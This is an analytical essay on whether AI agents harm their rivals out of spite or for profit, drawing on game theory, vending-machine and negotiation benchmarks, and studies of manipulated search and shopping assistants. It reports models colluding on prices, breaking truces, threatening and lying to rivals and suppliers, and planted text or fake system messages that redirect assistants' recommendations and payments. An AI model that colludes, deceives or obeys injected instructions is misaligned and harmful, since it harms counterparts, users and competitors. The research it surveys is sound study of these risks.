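In one of these games, which resembles the contest for a shared machine, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total to each of them. Each agent receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. At equilibrium both bid 0.5 and each earns 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. In one run, one agent bid 0.1 and the other bid 0.2. The first agent noted that it was earning 0.57, more than before, and kept its bid low. The other agent was earning 1.13 if it valued the resource equally, as the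 first assumed, so an agent that cared about the gap would have retaliated at once.

This restraint is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt had recommended low bids and told the agents to punish anyone who exploited them. Yao and colleagues also fitted the agents' behaviour to a formula in which each agent adds a fraction of the others' payoffs to its own. That fraction is k with the sign reversed. It tended towards 1 when the agents were alike, and fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent stopped cooperating. But the fraction can't be negative under their formula for it, so a spiteful agent would have appeared indifferent.

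None of these findings contradicts the theory of relative profit, because none of the experiments selected agents by comparing them with their rivals. The agents pursued their own profit, so k was 0, and in a repeated game an agent may earn more by not provoking the others. To test the theory, researchers would have to keep the same market and copy whichever agent finished ahead of its competitors.

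### Why cartels depend on harm

Cartels and spite rely on the same channel, a firm's ability to lower its rival's profit by making more units. In the two-firm market, each member of a cartel makes 3 units and earns 18. A member that cares only about its own profit can cheat by making 4.5 units, which raises its profit to 20.25 and lowers its partner's to 13.5. If the partner responds by making 4 units from then on, both soon earn 16, so the cheater gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating is therefore unprofitable unless the game is about to end. If the partner couldn't lower the cheater's profit, a self-interested member would have no reason to keep to 3 units.

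A firm can also profit from its power to harm rivals without forming a cartel. Suppose a firm always makes 6 units, and its rival knows this and makes the most profitable reply, which is 3. The stubborn firm earns 18, more than the 16 it would earn at equilibrium, and the rival earns 9. When two stubborn firms meet, however, both earn nothing. In a large population of firms that meet at random, with selection based only on their own profit, the stubborn type would spread until it made up two elevenths of the population. Macé and colleagues describe this deterrence route.

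A cartel is of little use to an agent that wants to finish ahead of its partner, since it raises both profits from 16 to 18 and leaves the gap unchanged. Such an agent does better by joining the cartel and then making 6 units while its partner still makes 3. It still earns 18, but its partner's profit drops from 18 to 9. The extent of the cheating is therefore evidence of the agent's motive, since an agent that only wanted profit would stop at 4.5 units.

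### Testing for punishment

High prices alone do not show whether firms would punish a rival for cutting its price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market and forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single period. They then compared its rival's next price in the copy with the same rival's price in the original, and measured the difference as a share of the cut. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has a response of 1. In this market, even a firm that only maximises its current profit has a response between 0.29 and 0.44, so a response must be larger than that to count as punishment.

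Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices, without further training, and only one punished a rival's price cut. Most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one. Some high prices came from crude rules of thumb. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, charged well over the monopoly price in the ordinary version of the market, but about the monopoly price when Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten. A change of currency would not change what a real cartel charges relative to its costs, so the model was probably reacting to the numbers themselves.

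A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was also trained by reinforcement learning. After playing only against copies of itself, it added a fixed markup to its costs and ignored its rival. After playing against a program that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high because the program would copy any cut. After playing against a program that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts.

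The last two versions, each playing against a copy of itself, earned almost the same as a cartel would. They did so even though one version did nothing when its partner cut prices and the other matched the cut in full. Even the matching version made a 10% price cut unprofitable for its partner in only four of nine training runs.

The model trained against the undercutting program never learned to wage a price war, although a war would have deterred the undercutting and recovered its cost. The model rarely tried one, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the model learned to wage them, but in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like those where they had been forced. Simpler algorithms that try every possible price eventually learned to wage price wars without being forced. Training may therefore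 fail to produce costly harm, even with a channel and a reward for it, if the harm takes several steps and the model seldom takes the first.

This training did not reward relative profit either. When the rival was a fixed program, the training compared the model's sessions across separate markets, without counting the rival's losses. The model had a reason to hurt the rival only if doing so would change the rival's later prices.

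### One vending machine or several

Andon Labs is a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, one model receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints. Andon Labs tells the model in the prompt that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. There are no competing machines, so this is another benchmark that scores models separately, although Andon Labs publishes a ranking.

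In Vending-Bench Arena, several AI models run vending machines at the same location. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money, and each is scored separately. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
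|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The balances in the first two rows of the Arena column come from a July 2026 contest that also included Kimi K3, which earned about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The other three models competed in September, in four games described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All five models earned between 12% and 37% less in the Arena than alone. Sharing customers would reduce earnings even if every model ignored the others, so these drops are evidence of a channel but not of deliberate harm.

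Some reports confuse the single-agent test with the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents the $11,182 as the result of "competitive vending machine operation" and links it to broken agreements with rivals, but Andon Labs lists that figure on its single-agent leaderboard. The error makes mistreating rivals look like the way to a record profit. In the Arena, where Opus 5 competed with rivals, it earned over $4,000 less and finished second.

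The objective may also differ between the tests. TechRepublic reports that Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the other models. The single-agent prompt contains no such instruction, and Andon Labs' summary of the Arena mentions only that scoring is individual. If TechRepublic is right, the Arena changes k as well as h, and an increase in harmful behaviour could come from the instruction instead of the shared location. Running the Arena with the single-agent prompt would separate these two effects.

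### What the models did to their rivals

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, formed a cartel in the Arena. According to the news site Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold goods at a markup to rivals desperate for stock. Selling to a desperate rival is ordinary profit-seeking and may leave the rival better off than an empty machine would. Recommending an expensive supplier is closer to sabotage. The adviser loses almost nothing by doing it, and a rival with higher costs has to charge more or earn less. But this harm also serves the adviser's own profit, since it can expect to win some of the rival's customers.

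Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 did threaten rivals that undercut an agreed price. In one message, it warned a competitor that two of the others had far deeper reserves and that the competitor "would bleed out first" in a price war, adding that it did not want this for any of them. A price war would have cost Opus 4.8 money too, but the threat was meant to restore high prices. If the competitor had given in, the threat would have cost Opus 4.8 nothing.

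In the five Arena runs covered by Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could influence the competitor's prices. It still finished behind both other models. Five runs are too few to show that colluding caused the poor result, especially since Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when running a machine alone.

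The July contest had the most open conflict. The models knew that their competitors were AI systems, but not which model ran which machine, because they had human pseudonyms. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50 wholesale, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5 matched that price, and Sol asked the management to punish Opus 5 for it. The complaint could have been another channel for affecting a competitor's payoff, but the management never acted on reports.

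Opus 5 later offered to end the price war, while its private reasoning contained a plan to keep undercutting on the most profitable products. It also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic.

Sol's one-cent cut is an example of undercutting for profit. If ten customers a day want the drink and two machines share them equally at $2.15, each machine earns $3.25 a day. If one machine charges $2.14, it can sell all ten drinks and earn $6.40. Its rival loses all its profit on the drink, but the cut would be just as attractive if nobody were scoring the rival. A deeper cut would have reduced the machine's profit without winning more customers.

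At $1.40, by contrast, the seller would lose ten cents on every can. That loss could still be an investment if it drove the rival out of business and let the seller raise its prices afterwards. A firm can also harm a rival at its own expense without selling below cost. The firm that raised its output from 4 to 6 had no costs and still sold at a price of 2, but it earned less than it could have. An investigator therefore has to compare the agent's price with the one that would have earned it the most, given what its rivals were charging and how they were likely to respond.

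By that standard, the reported conduct looks like profit-seeking. Cartels raise rivals' profits as well as the agent's own, and an agent gains by breaking a truce whether or not it cares about its competitor. Opus 5's plan to keep undercutting on its most profitable products suggests an interest in margins, although an agent trying to beat its competitor would probably target those products first too.

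In the single-agent test, Opus 5.5 ran a machine alone and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged about a fifth less than it really had. Andon Labs counts this as a lie because the model's reasoning showed it calculating the false figures. The model had no rival to hurt, so similar lies to suppliers in the Arena can be explained without rivalry and are not in themselves evidence of it.

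Models also differ in how they use the same channel. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in its games and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol did not collude either, and it won three of the four September games. Andon Labs tested finished models and did not copy or retrain the winners, so the differences come from the developers' earlier training. The models often identify the games as simulations, which makes it harder to predict how they would treat a real competitor.

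The last few days of the simulated year would be a good place to look for costly harm, because an agent no longer has time to earn back what it loses in a price war. Earlier in the year, a price war might be profitable if it frightened a competitor into raising its prices or drove it out of business. In the last few days, an agent that cares only about its own balance should charge whatever brings in the most money, but an agent that wants to finish first would still have a reason to sell at a loss if that cost a close competitor more.

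## Negotiations between agents

Two agents that bargain over a deal affect each other directly, because the terms they agree on determine what both earn, whereas competing sellers mostly affect each other through their customers.

### Counterparts and rivals

An agent's *counterpart* is the agent on the other side of its deal. A negotiator always has a channel for affecting its counterpart's payoff, but the two are rivals only if selection depends on how their results compare.

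Suppose two agents have 100 to divide. The proposer offers the responder 30 and would keep 70. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If selection ranks the responder against the proposer, the responder should refuse, because a refusal leaves them tied and a deal leaves it 40 behind. If selection ranks the responder against other responders, each bargaining with its own proposer, it should accept, because 30 is better than 0. Refusing reduces the responder's payoff by 30 and the proposer's by 70 in both cases, but the weight k on the proposer's loss is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

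If selection compares each of n agents with the average of the others, an agent does better by refusing any offer below 100/n. This threshold is 50 with two agents and 10 with ten. It also applies to the share the proposer keeps. When selection compares two agents only with each other, an even split is therefore the only deal both can accept, and it leaves them no better placed than no deal would, so they have no reason to trade.

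A firm that chooses among buying agents normally compares them with one another. It might give three models the same shopping list and keep the one that spends the least. The suppliers' profits don't affect this choice, so a model that refused a good price to hurt a supplier would fall behind the other two. When an evaluator scores models on head-to-head bargaining, however, the counterpart is also a candidate, so a model could improve its ranking by reducing the counterpart's payoff.

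### Ranking models by their share of a deal

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 language models as negotiators, using scenarios adapted from business-school courses. Each negotiator has a private fallback, which is the payoff it gets if the talks fail. Its surplus is what it gets from a deal beyond that fallback. The ranking depends on each model's share of the combined surplus.

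A model can raise its share of the surplus from a negotiation by insisting on a deal that shrinks the total. Suppose one deal gives each side a surplus of 30, and another gives the first side 28 and the second 20. By insisting on the second deal, the first side loses 2, reduces its counterpart's surplus by 10 and raises its own share from 50% to 58%. Here k is the model's own surplus divided by its counterpart's, as when customers divide their business in proportion to results, so k is 1 at an even split. This doesn't work when the two sides negotiate only over price, because the total is then fixed. But a job offer also covers the start date, the location and the benefits. A candidate could insist on a start date that is slightly worse for itself because that date is much worse for the recruiter.

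The benchmark also tests the opposite incentive. Two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, and their score is their combined surplus as a share of the maximum, which makes k equal to −1. Copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, compared with 87% for pairs of business students. GPT-5 was also the clear leader at haggling over a price, so a model can be good at both claiming a large share and creating joint gains.

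A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between a model's lie rate and its counterpart's was associated with the model getting about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus, although other differences between the models might explain this. The lie rate of one model, o4-mini-high, was 6% in negotiations over several issues and 47% in price haggling, where claims about costs or other quotes are hard to check. These lies harm the counterpart for the liar's gain. The ranking made the models rivals, but Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested models that were already trained, so the results could not affect how the models bargained.

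A tournament can weaken the incentive to harm a counterpart by adding up each model's earnings over many opponents. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), every model meets every other as both buyer and seller. If an organiser ranked ten models by total earnings in such a tournament, refusing an offer would help a model beat the average only if the offer gave it less than a tenth of the combined gains from the deal. This design also shows which models lead their opponents into deals that leave those opponents worse off than no deal.

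### Spite as a commitment

An agent may also gain from spite when selection does not depend on its counterpart's results. Macé and colleagues describe this deterrence route, which the same division of 100 illustrates.

Suppose a responder values the proposer's loss as highly as its own gain. It will refuse any offer below 50 out of 100, even though refusing costs it money. A proposer that knows this and cares only about its own earnings will offer 50, whereas it would offer 1 to a responder that accepts anything. The spiteful responder earns far more and never has to refuse an offer. A more spiteful responder can earn even more. If it gives the proposer's loss four times as much weight as its own gain, it will refuse anything below 80, and the proposer will offer 80 because it prefers 20 to nothing.

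A spiteful disposition gives a responder an advantage over other responders only if the proposer can observe it. Macé and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya that selection does not favour preferences about others' payoffs when those preferences can't be observed. If proposers can't tell spiteful responders from ordinary ones and make everyone the same offer, spiteful responders never earn more than ordinary ones. When fewer than about half of responders are spiteful, proposers do best by offering 1, which ordinary responders accept and spiteful ones refuse. When spiteful responders are in the majority, proposers do best by offering 50, which benefits both kinds equally.

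A responder benefits from being spiteful only if the proposer also adapts. If the proposer always offers 30, a spiteful responder that rejects the offer loses 30 each time. Macé and colleagues expect AI systems to react too little to changes in one another's spitefulness, because the systems may lack information about each other's preferences or may have already committed to a way of bargaining. They therefore expect that making a system less spiteful would reduce its payoffs from negotiation only slightly.

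Both conditions are hard to meet in the markets that AI agents now enter. Anthropic points out that agents arrive with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. A model could still gain a reputation if thousands of copies bargained under one name, because a counterpart that had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the rest.

An agent that cares only about its long-run earnings could build a reputation for refusing low offers and win the same concessions as a spiteful agent. The two would behave differently only if no future counterpart could learn what they did. In that case, the self-interested agent would accept an offer of 30, while the spiteful one would still refuse it.

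Suppose that two ordinary agents split 100 evenly, while a tough agent insists on 80. An ordinary agent settles for 20 when it meets a tough one, but two tough agents reach no deal and both earn nothing. If agents meet at random and are selected on their own earnings, tough agents spread only up to a point, as the stubborn firms that always made 6 units did. Here, that point is 60% of the population. Both kinds then earn 32 on average, compared with 50 when everyone was ordinary, and 36% of meetings end without a deal.

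In games like this, the harder one player pushes, the less the other gains by pushing back, which economists call *strategic substitution*. Macé and colleagues suggest removing such games from training because they can select for spiteful preferences even when developers score each agent only on its own payoff.

### Bargaining on behalf of users

In studies where AI agents bargain for buyers and sellers, the agents have usually lost value through weak bargaining or delay. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine language models as buyers and sellers of real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The researchers instructed buyers to get the lowest possible price and sellers to make the most profit, without mentioning any comparison with the other side.

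Stronger models gained at the expense of weaker ones. When DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, the average price over a common set of deals was about $1.42 million. When GPT-3.5 was the seller instead, DeepSeek-R1 paid 14% less. The seller's profit must have fallen by a larger proportion, because its wholesale costs were the same. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, the price was only 1 to 2% higher. Each agent could affect only its counterpart's payoff. The researchers compared the models afterwards but did not retrain or replace any of them.

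Some of the worst losses came from agents that conceded too much. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, and as a seller it accepted prices below wholesale in about 8%. Some buyers also kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks hit the 30-round limit. This happened mostly when weaker models had low budgets. The lowest budget was 20% below the wholesale cost, so no acceptable deal existed, and the buyer's persistence need not have been spite. These buyers wasted time and computing power, but the seller lost no profitable sale.

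Agents can also lose much of a deal's value by taking too long to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, language models reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational agents. The models' deals captured 95% of the available surplus before the cost of delay but 66% after it, compared with 96% for rational agents.

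Delay works like a partial refusal when each extra round reduces a deal's value. If each round destroys a tenth of the value, a responder offered 30 out of 100 loses 3 by waiting a round, while the proposer loses 7. An agent ranked against its counterpart could therefore gain by stalling. The supply-chain study measured its agents against the theoretical optimum, not against each other, so they had no such incentive. Slow bargaining is a simpler explanation for their losses than spite, especially since they nearly always agreed eventually.

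Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded in a Slack channel without asking anyone to approve a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each agent had an even chance of running Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees then exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

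Opus got better terms than Haiku as both seller and buyer. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. These gains came at the expense of counterparts, but buyers could also raise prices for one another. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and bids from several interested buyers raised the price to $65.

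Nobody selected these agents for their results, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. But a survey of the employees suggests how customers might have selected them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. People also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Customers who can't see what another agent would have obtained put little pressure on agents to bargain well. They would also be slow to drop an agent that wasted their money to hurt a seller.

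Some employees had told their agents to bargain aggressively. This had no statistically significant effect on how often their items sold or on the prices they paid. Their items sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from higher asking prices. The result is only weak evidence against the commitment argument, because bargaining aggressively is different from being known to walk away, and a week of trading gave the agents little chance to build a reputation.

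### Harm to third parties

A negotiator can also harm a rival that takes no part in the deal, for example by buying exclusivity. Suppose a supplier earns 4 by selling to shop B, and shop A pays it 5 to stop. The supplier gains 1, so it has a reason to agree. Shop B has to buy elsewhere and loses 12. If B keeps its customers, A has paid 5 for nothing. This is spiteful in the payoff sense, and selection favours it when k is above 5/12. If B's customers switch to A and bring in more than 5, A has harmed B for gain.

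An agent can also take a partner that a rival needed. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) studies this kind of competition in a simulated freight market where shippers hire carriers. Nine negotiating programs, none of them a language model, competed in each role. Every carrier bargained with every shipper at the same time, and a matching procedure then paired them. Shippers preferred the cheapest carrier that had agreed to a deal, and carriers preferred the shipper that paid the most. A carrier could therefore agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

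One carrier program learned to bargain through reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations. It won a job 62% of the time with nine shippers for nine carriers, but only 16% of the time with seven shippers. A second program trained against other carriers, with a penalty whenever a rival took the job. It won a job 92% of the time even when shippers were scarce, but only by accepting low prices. Counting negotiations without a job as zero, it averaged $36 above the route's normal price. The first program averaged $41 despite winning far fewer jobs, although the difference was within the margin of error. The penalty depended only on whether the second program itself lost the job, so the training did not reward it for a rival's loss.

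The simplest program in the tournament lowered its price on a fixed schedule that took no account of other carriers. It would have made the same concessions to the same shippers if it had been the only carrier. When shippers were scarce, it won a job 94% of the time but averaged $62 below the normal price. These results make it look spiteful because, by the study's measure, it was losing money while taking jobs that other carriers wanted.

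Selection on relative margins would probably not favour this program. With eight rivals, k is 1/8, so taking a job worth $200 to one of them would make up for only $25 of the $62. However, an owner who counted completed jobs would have ranked it first. The researchers kept all the programs fixed during the tournament, so none spread or disappeared because of its results.

False information is a third way to harm a rival. A buyer that invents a cheaper quote harms only the seller it is talking to, but a seller that lies about a competitor can take customers away from that competitor. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested such lies in a simulated market of restaurants and building contractors. Customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

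The researchers added false claims to some businesses' descriptions. Some were invented awards or customer reviews. Others were warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants, or a fake emergency system message saying that a named competitor had closed after an *E. coli* outbreak. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the research, reports that fake system instructions made customers' agents running GPT-4o and two smaller models send every payment to the business that had planted the instructions.

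Competitors therefore lost sales because of a lie told to somebody else. The dishonest business received the payments they lost, so this too was harm done for gain. It would have been closer to spite if the business had lied about one competitor and the customer had then gone to a third business. The experiment shows that the channel exists, but it provides little evidence about whether models would use it, because the researchers wrote the false claims themselves. They also didn't let the agents learn from their results, and they didn't replace the less successful agents.

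Businesses could also take customers from each other by replying faster. When a customer's agent could receive three proposals, it chose the first one to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. If owners kept the business agents that sold the most, selection would favour quick replies, and slower businesses would lose sales as a by-product.

An agent can protect itself against lies by comparing sources. Anthropic tested this by having a Claude model make 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. In a route-choosing task, Mythos 5 remained about 85% accurate as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. But comparison requires a second source, and the customers' agents in Microsoft's market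 often paid before considering another offer.

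## Search results, recommendations and training data

Agents that never trade or bargain can still affect each other through what they write. Models now produce product descriptions, news posts and campaign speeches, and other models read such text when they answer questions or recommend products. An agent can draw readers away from a rival with its text, or make claims about the rival that readers act on. The text can also end up in the data a developer uses to train the rival's successor.

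### Competing for attention

Suppose a website divides its readers among three agents, A, B and C, in proportion to their quality scores of 4, 4 and 2. A then lowers B's score to 2, for example by persuading readers that B is unreliable.

| | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the attack | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| After an attack that costs A nothing | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After an attack that lowers A's own score to 3 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
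| If A raises its own score to 6 instead | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

If A loses no points by attacking, its share rises from 40% to 50%, but C's also rises from 20% to 25%. If A loses one point by attacking, C, which loses none, gains three times as many percentage points as A does, and A's lead over C shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 14. The attack would then backfire if A were mainly competing with C for a place.

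The bystander's gain weakens the incentive to harm a rival when doing so requires a sacrifice. A gains from attacking B only if it gives up less than 1⅓ points to do so, and C gains from attacking B only if it gives up less than half a point. A and C would each do better if the other attacked instead. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) describes sabotage among lobbyists as a "small number" phenomenon for this reason, which is consistent with the weight on each rival shrinking as rivals are added.

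B is a better target than C because halving B's score removes two points from the total, while halving C's removes one. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, reports that people also direct most sabotage at the most able competitor. In one laboratory contest among three people, players sabotaged the leader more heavily, and they worked less hard early on because they expected this.

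All of this assumes a fixed number of readers. If the site starts with 100 readers and loses 20 when B's score falls, A's share rises from 40% to 50%, but A still has 40 readers. An owner would therefore reward the attack only if they ranked agents by share rather than by number of readers.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each task, they gave the model real material, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and instructed it to stay faithful to that material. The model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different character descriptions, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version most readers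 chose, and the other also taught it to predict the readers' comments.

The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of their contests against the untrained ones. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). El and Zou treated these choices as independent, but the choices came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is probably less certain than their statistical test implies.

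El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other harmful content. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with readers' comments.

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
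| Figures not in the source, in speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Figures not in the source, in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Most of these rates rose, but from low levels. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation cited in the abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%; Llama's rate fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. In the version with the larger sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

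The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers only by traits such as age, education and income, populist language still rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%. Invented figures in speeches became no more or less common on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The experiment measured deception of audiences, not harm to rivals. A rival's loss appears only in the win rate, and the rival was another version of the same model describing the same product. Neither version saw the other's text, so a message could hurt its competitor only by winning, as with leaderboard votes. One campaign speech written after training attacked the "radical progressive left", but both speeches in that contest supported the same candidate, so no opponent could lose votes.

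In the experiment, deception increased when training rewarded success with an audience, though the reward may not explain all of the increase. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of the time, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the rise came from the readers' preferences.

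To test whether models harm their rivals, an experimenter could have them sell different products, let them read each other's pitches, and give the people reading the pitches a third product to choose from. A claim that drove readers from a rival's product to the third one would hurt the rival without winning the sale for the model that made the claim.

Models attack each other in debates when told that their survival is at stake. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. A combined score for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated self-praise and belittling opponents rose from 0.27 to 1.18 when the models wrote persuasive essays, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual questions. Self-praise was the most common of these behaviours, ahead of inflammatory language and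 attacks on opponents.

Comments from a neutral judge lowered the score on persuasive essays to 0.71. But the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 20% to 10% when the judge took part. Ma and colleagues changed the models' instructions but did not train them on the outcomes, so the attacks are evidence of how models respond to a threat, not of the effects of selection.

### Claims that other models act on

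Sellers have long made claims about their competitors. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite advertisements in which the soup maker Progresso pointed out that 95 of Campbell's soups contained monosodium glutamate, after which Campbell's US soup sales fell by 4 to 5%. A true claim like this harms the rival but informs the buyer. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about politics, where exposing an opponent's lies can count as sabotage and still help voters.

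Sellers can now also direct such claims at shopping assistants and search engines built on language models. The model reads several web pages before it recommends anything, and sellers control much of that text. Writing pages so that these models will cite or recommend them is called *generative engine optimisation*.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) gave an early demonstration that adding text to web pages to influence a model can hurt competitors. They built pages for invented products. Without the added text, Bing's assistant always recommended both of two comparable cameras. With it, the assistant recommended the favoured camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The favoured camera already appeared every time, so its whole advantage came from its rival being recommended less often. A real seller would still profit,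 since some buyers who saw only one camera would buy it.

Nestaas and colleagues also placed the text on a page belonging to neither competitor, promoting one invented newspaper and instructing the assistant to ignore the others. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, compared with 95% or more when the text was on the favoured product's own page. In 80% of the successful attempts, the assistant's answer did not mention the page that had influenced it. A competitor that lost recommendations this way would have trouble finding out who was responsible.

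When four products competed, each did better by using manipulative text, whatever the others did, but all of them were recommended less often when manipulation became common. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several manipulative pages. This left fewer recommendations for the products to share, just as the agents on the website had less attention to share after readers left.

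These results describe systems from 2024, but newer models can still be manipulated. In *SCI-Defense* (2026), a study of 1,152 attacks on product rankings, the promoted item reached the top three 57% of the time, compared with 17% without an attack. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that AI search engines filter out older tricks for raising a page's rank, but that text aimed at the language model still works. A seller may not need its own page, because *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes how ordinary users' posts can influence agents that research a question online.

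Attackers can also use images for this kind of manipulation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes small changes to a picture that make a model misjudge what it shows. In one test, ChatGPT's browser recommended a watch made of candy as "more premium" than its competitors. The technique could also make a competitor's product look worse, but the attacker would first have to get the altered picture displayed for that product.

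The percentages in different studies are hard to compare. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on the same 729 targets and found that changing only the evaluation script altered the measured gains fivefold. Methods that repeatedly queried the live system gained the most. *SafeGEO* (2026) compares each manipulated page with a truthful rewrite in the same format, which helps separate the effect of dishonesty from that of better presentation.

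### From promotion to attacks on rivals

An agent that tries only to raise its own rank may find that claims about rivals help. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), an attacking program repeatedly edited a tour company's web page and checked how a recommendation model ranked the company. In one example, its first edits praised the company in general terms and moved it from unranked to fourth. By the seventh round, the program had found that the model gave weight to specific figures, so it added numerical comparisons with named competitors, and the company rose to second.

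This is harm done for gain, because the same edit lowered the competitors' rankings and raised the company's. If an owner kept whichever writing agent achieved the best ranking, selection would favour agents that write such comparisons. The effect is also quick and easy to attribute to the agent, since the ranking can change as soon as the model reads the new page.

Copying a rival's claim can hurt the rival even if the copier never mentions that rival. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to choose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. The models always chose the well-known brand until some of the invented brands included made-up claims of clinical evidence.

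| Invented brands making the claim | Well-known brand's share | Average share of each brand making the claim |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

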